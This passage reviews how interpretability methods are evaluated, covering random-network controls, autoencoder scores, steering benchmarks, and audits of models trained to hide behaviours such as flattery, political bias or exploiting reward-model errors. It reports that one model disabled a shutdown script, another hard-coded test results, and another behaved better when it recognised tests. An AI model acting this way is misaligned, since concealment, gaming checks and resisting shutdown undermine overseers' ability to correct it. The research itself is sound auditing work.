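The measures are more useful for large differences between autoencoders than for small ones. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between the measures when the autoencoders had very different designs, but only 0.08 among Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting. Researchers who improve autoencoders usually make small changes like these.

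### Random-network controls

Another way to test a score is to apply the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The paper looks for correlations between the network's activations on 300 film reviews and whether each review was positive. Many correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

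The paper calls this the easy case, because the usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random weights still give "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews. The right comparison for a trained network is therefore with random networks instead of with guessing. The paper counts how many random networks do at least as well as the trained one:

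p = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of random networks).

If probes on 4 out of 100 random versions of a network match the score of the probe on the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. On 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the words and requires no learned processing.

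Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with randomised weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores for the trained and random networks were also often similar.

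The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, so the score measured what it was designed to measure. But a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder found something the model had learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

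Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In their main comparison, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on description (0.87 vs 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 vs 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 vs 0.72).

The autoencoders could still learn a good deal under this restriction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely different direction, far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. Freezing the directions completely lowered the RAVEL score to between 0.57 and 0.62, and lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. But with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck,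 and sparse probing with a single feature still scored 0.70, the same as for a fully trained autoencoder at that level of sparsity.

A method passes the random-network control if its result on the trained network is clearly different from its results on random ones. Passing shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is correct, that it is the only one that fits, or that the network uses what the method found. For example, gradient times input badly underestimates the removal effect at x = 1 on a network that has learned 1 − e^(−5x), but it could easily pass the control because random networks would compute other functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the control "a low bar".

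Failing a test on a random network does not always count against a method. Activation patching returns the exact removal effect in such a network, and that effect is real even though training did not produce it.

The choice of control also matters. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places, it kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. By the final layers, the trained model did significantly better than the randomised versions. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers add, which randomising the whole model would not do.

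### The case for stand-in scores

The best argument for these scores is that they take little compute, they filter out broken methods, and using several together can reveal what one alone would miss. Each of these claims holds only in some settings.

Stand-in scores take much less work than experiments with people, and SAEBench aims to evaluate an autoencoder in one to two hours. But for input features, they do not always take less computation than measuring a target directly. If an image has 100 regions, a full deletion curve takes about 100 model runs for each method. Another 100 runs would give the exact removal effect of every region, and researchers could use those values to score every method. If removal effects would answer the question, saving computation is no reason to prefer the curve. The case for stand-in scores is stronger for Shapley values, which take far more runs to compute,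 and for autoencoder features, which have no agreed reference.

The scores can filter out some obvious failures. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, description scores fell almost to chance. But the same scores did not reject autoencoders trained on random networks, and autoencoders with good scores still did worse than plain prompting in AxBench, a test of steering language models. Scores can also reject good methods, as ROAR does when data are redundant and SCR did with the perfect autoencoder. Before using a score as a filter, researchers can apply it to one explanation they know is right and one they know is worthless. SCR would have failed this check before anyone used it to choose between designs.

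Using several scores together helped in SAEBench, where reconstruction alone would not have shown the strengths of Matryoshka autoencoders. It helps most when the scores make different assumptions. LATEC's three simplicity scores all ignored the positions of pixels, so the second and third added little. Combining scores also cannot settle small differences when the scores barely agree with each other, as Chanin found for similar autoencoders. In that study, for many of the measures, the best of four settings was different for each of three training seeds.

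## Comparison by success at a practical task

Researchers can also test a method's usefulness directly by giving it to a person or an AI agent, setting a task, and measuring how often the user succeeds. The methods don't need to estimate the same quantity, or any quantity at all. Researchers can therefore compare a probe, a list of features and a paragraph of text with each other, and with ordinary techniques such as asking the model a question.

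### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the fullest case for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). They recommend starting from a real goal, such as catching a model that deceives people, and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

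The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what the lower error allowed anyone to do. It learned more from testing autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. Autoencoders did help people discover things they hadn't known to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Given these mixed results, the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

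Reconstruction error has an exact reference value, the original activation. The team had difficulty because nobody knew how useful an accurate reconstruction was, so their experience isn't evidence against reference values in general.

Nanda and colleagues also advise trying simple methods first, including methods that ignore the model's internals. For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A simple internal method worked for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated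 with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused mainly on a long-term plan to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

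### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, using two layers of each of two Gemma-2 models. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

In the detection task, a method scores new texts for the presence of a concept. The result is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

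In the steering task, a method has to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent paragraph about the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 0.

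| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

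Prompting, fine-tuning and word counts are the baselines from outside interpretability. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

The word-count classifier doesn't use the language model, but its detection score was within 0.03 of the best, so much of this task required no information about the model's internals. The linear probe was almost as good as the best method at detection but poor at steering, so a method's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

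Prompting's lead over the autoencoders in steering was also wider on the larger model. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' score stayed near 0.16.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were poorly described. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to any sport, steering with it will fail a test about baseball. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching their activity to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score, though not to prompting's. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and used a filter that favours features with a strong influence on the output. Their result shows that some features steer well when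 labelled correctly, but a typical feature may not.

### Finding hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to a safety investigation. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

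The auditor is a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the guesses matches that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The baseline agent could only chat with the model.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs (%) |
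|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Sampling the user's side of the chat, with many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the audited model's internals. Each uses a second language model to write varied prompts, then returns all of the audited model's responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools gave no improvement over chat.

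Five tools use the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training.

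### Audits with natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other uses that text to approximate the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to minimise the difference between the original activation and the approximation, an objective that does not reward the text for being true.

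They then tested whether the texts help an auditor. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented academic paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reason.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and wrote a report. The main score was the percentage of reports that identified the root cause: the model has learned that its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models. A report that only described a habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, didn't count. The comparisons included agents that could talk to the model but not see its internals, and agents that could search its training data.

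According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new method but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Without the method, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The method mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The results with training data were different. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, so the new method didn't help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. The new method raised these agents' success rate.

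### What a task score combines

Suppose a model that screens job applicants has 500 inputs. Removing the applicant's postcode changes the model's score by 0.40, and removing any other input changes it by at most 0.01. Method A returns all 500 effects exactly, in the order of the columns in the data file. Method B estimates every effect at half its true size and returns only the three largest, with the names of their inputs. An agent reads the first 50 lines of either method's output and reports the largest effect it finds.

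The agent always finds the postcode with B, but with A it succeeds only if the postcode is in the first 50 columns, which happens 10% of the time if every position is equally likely. B gives the higher success rate even though its estimate for the postcode is off by 0.20 and A's is exact. Sorting A's list would raise the success rate with A to 100% without changing any estimate.

Agents in AuditBench had similar difficulties. In two thirds of the runs where they could use plain text completion, they never tried it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have succeeded with the same features, so a tool's low score can reflect the agent's skill.

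The arms of an experiment can also receive different amounts of information. AuditBench's 25,000-token limit doesn't include tool output, so an agent with generated prompts could see many more of the model's responses than an agent that had to write every message. Some of the tools' advantage may come from that extra evidence. Pando avoids this problem by giving every method the same ten inputs.

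Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The sparse autoencoder used the same layer, so the choice of layer doesn't bias the comparison between the two methods. However, a success rate of 12% to 15% may be optimistic for a first audit.

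Success depends as much on the difficulty of the task as on the tool. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest group. It suited those models because they had learned their behaviour from documents, and in text completion a model continues a document. A benchmark with only that group would have made text completion look far better than it does overall.

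Finally, the results depend on how success is graded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an existing grading rule because it gave too little credit to reports based on evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the rule until it matched their judgements of 22 reports, then froze it and graded every run. The change is reasonable if the goal is to find the cause by any route, but it favours methods that read internals. Publishing the success rates under both rules would show how much the change affected the results.

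### Whether success shows that an explanation is true

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretability claim has to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that changing a model's behaviour is not enough to establish one. In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine form, and in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Changing the neuron's activity changes the translation whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but only the first explanation suggests a bias about professions. Only sentences in which profession and gender don't coincide, such as one about a male nurse, can show which explanation is right.

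Natural language autoencoders show that a useful method can produce false statements. The text they generate often includes details that aren't in the input, such as a quotation about wearing a white jacket. Statements about general themes are more reliable, as are statements that recur at neighbouring words.

These errors matter less when researchers can check the texts against other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with the answers left in the original language. The data confirmed the explanation, but if it had been wrong, the search would only have wasted some time.

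Other uses have no such check. The method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as tests, but nobody can directly observe what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect the belief, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and the readings generally moved in the expected direction. They conclude that the readings are useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

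*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Nanda and colleagues' position, argues more broadly that requiring methods to beat prompting on a task selects for those that improve the score, whether or not they lead to understanding. It adds that natural language autoencoders fail on both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text and the text may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses in the text, but their method beat the alternatives in the audits without training data, so the claim that it fails on usefulness is too strong.

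Nanda and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They warn that a lie detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark by recognising phrases such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They also agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind. Their own team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. On that schedule, the Alignment Research Center would probably have stopped its work on random networks early.

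Their best reply is that accuracy has no practical value if the quantity is unimportant. An exact score for every pixel of a medical scan doesn't tell a hospital whether the model will work with a new scanner. They add that a task can test understanding, for example by requiring a prediction that could turn out to be false. Testing the translation model on a sentence about a male nurse would do this, and would also satisfy Lee and colleagues' demand. The two sides therefore disagree most about tasks like steering, where a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to its explanation.

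### Running both comparisons on the same models

Researchers can run both kinds of comparison on a model if they can calculate the reference value and have a task for which that value should matter. AuditBench's models are suitable because anyone can download and modify them. Researchers could measure how much removing each phrase from a set of prompts changes the hidden behaviour, then check how closely several attribution methods' estimates match those effects. They could then give each method's estimates to the same agent, in the same format and with the same prompts.

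Two further arms would make the results much easier to interpret, one giving an agent the exact effects and the other giving an agent the same numbers in random order. The table shows three invented sets of results, as percentages of successful runs.

| Arm | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Effects in random order | 34 | 35 | 34 |
| Method A, large error | 40 | 36 | 56 |
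| Method B, small error | 48 | 35 | 48 |
| Exact effects | 50 | 36 | 50 |

In the first result, the two comparisons agree, since methods with smaller errors succeed more often. A perfect estimator could add only about 2 percentage points to method B's success rate. This would be good evidence that estimating this quantity accurately helps with this task.

In the second case, even the exact effects barely help. Either the quantity is irrelevant to the task or the agent can't use it, and a better estimator would solve neither problem. Repeating the test with a more capable agent could help show which explanation is right.

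In the third case, method A beats the exact effects, so its advantage can't come from estimating them accurately. Its errors may happen to exaggerate the effects of the phrases that matter for the audit, or its scores may depend on something else about the model that the agent finds useful. Researchers would then have a reason to look for a different target quantity that method A estimates well.

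Evidence on this question is limited. As natural language autoencoders trained, their reconstructions improved, and so did their results on five tests where researchers knew what the texts should reveal. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one test. But the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than those for two smaller Claude models. Reconstruction accuracy alone therefore can't be used to predict which model's autoencoder will be more informative. This doesn't show that reconstruction is a poor guide, because the models themselves differ.
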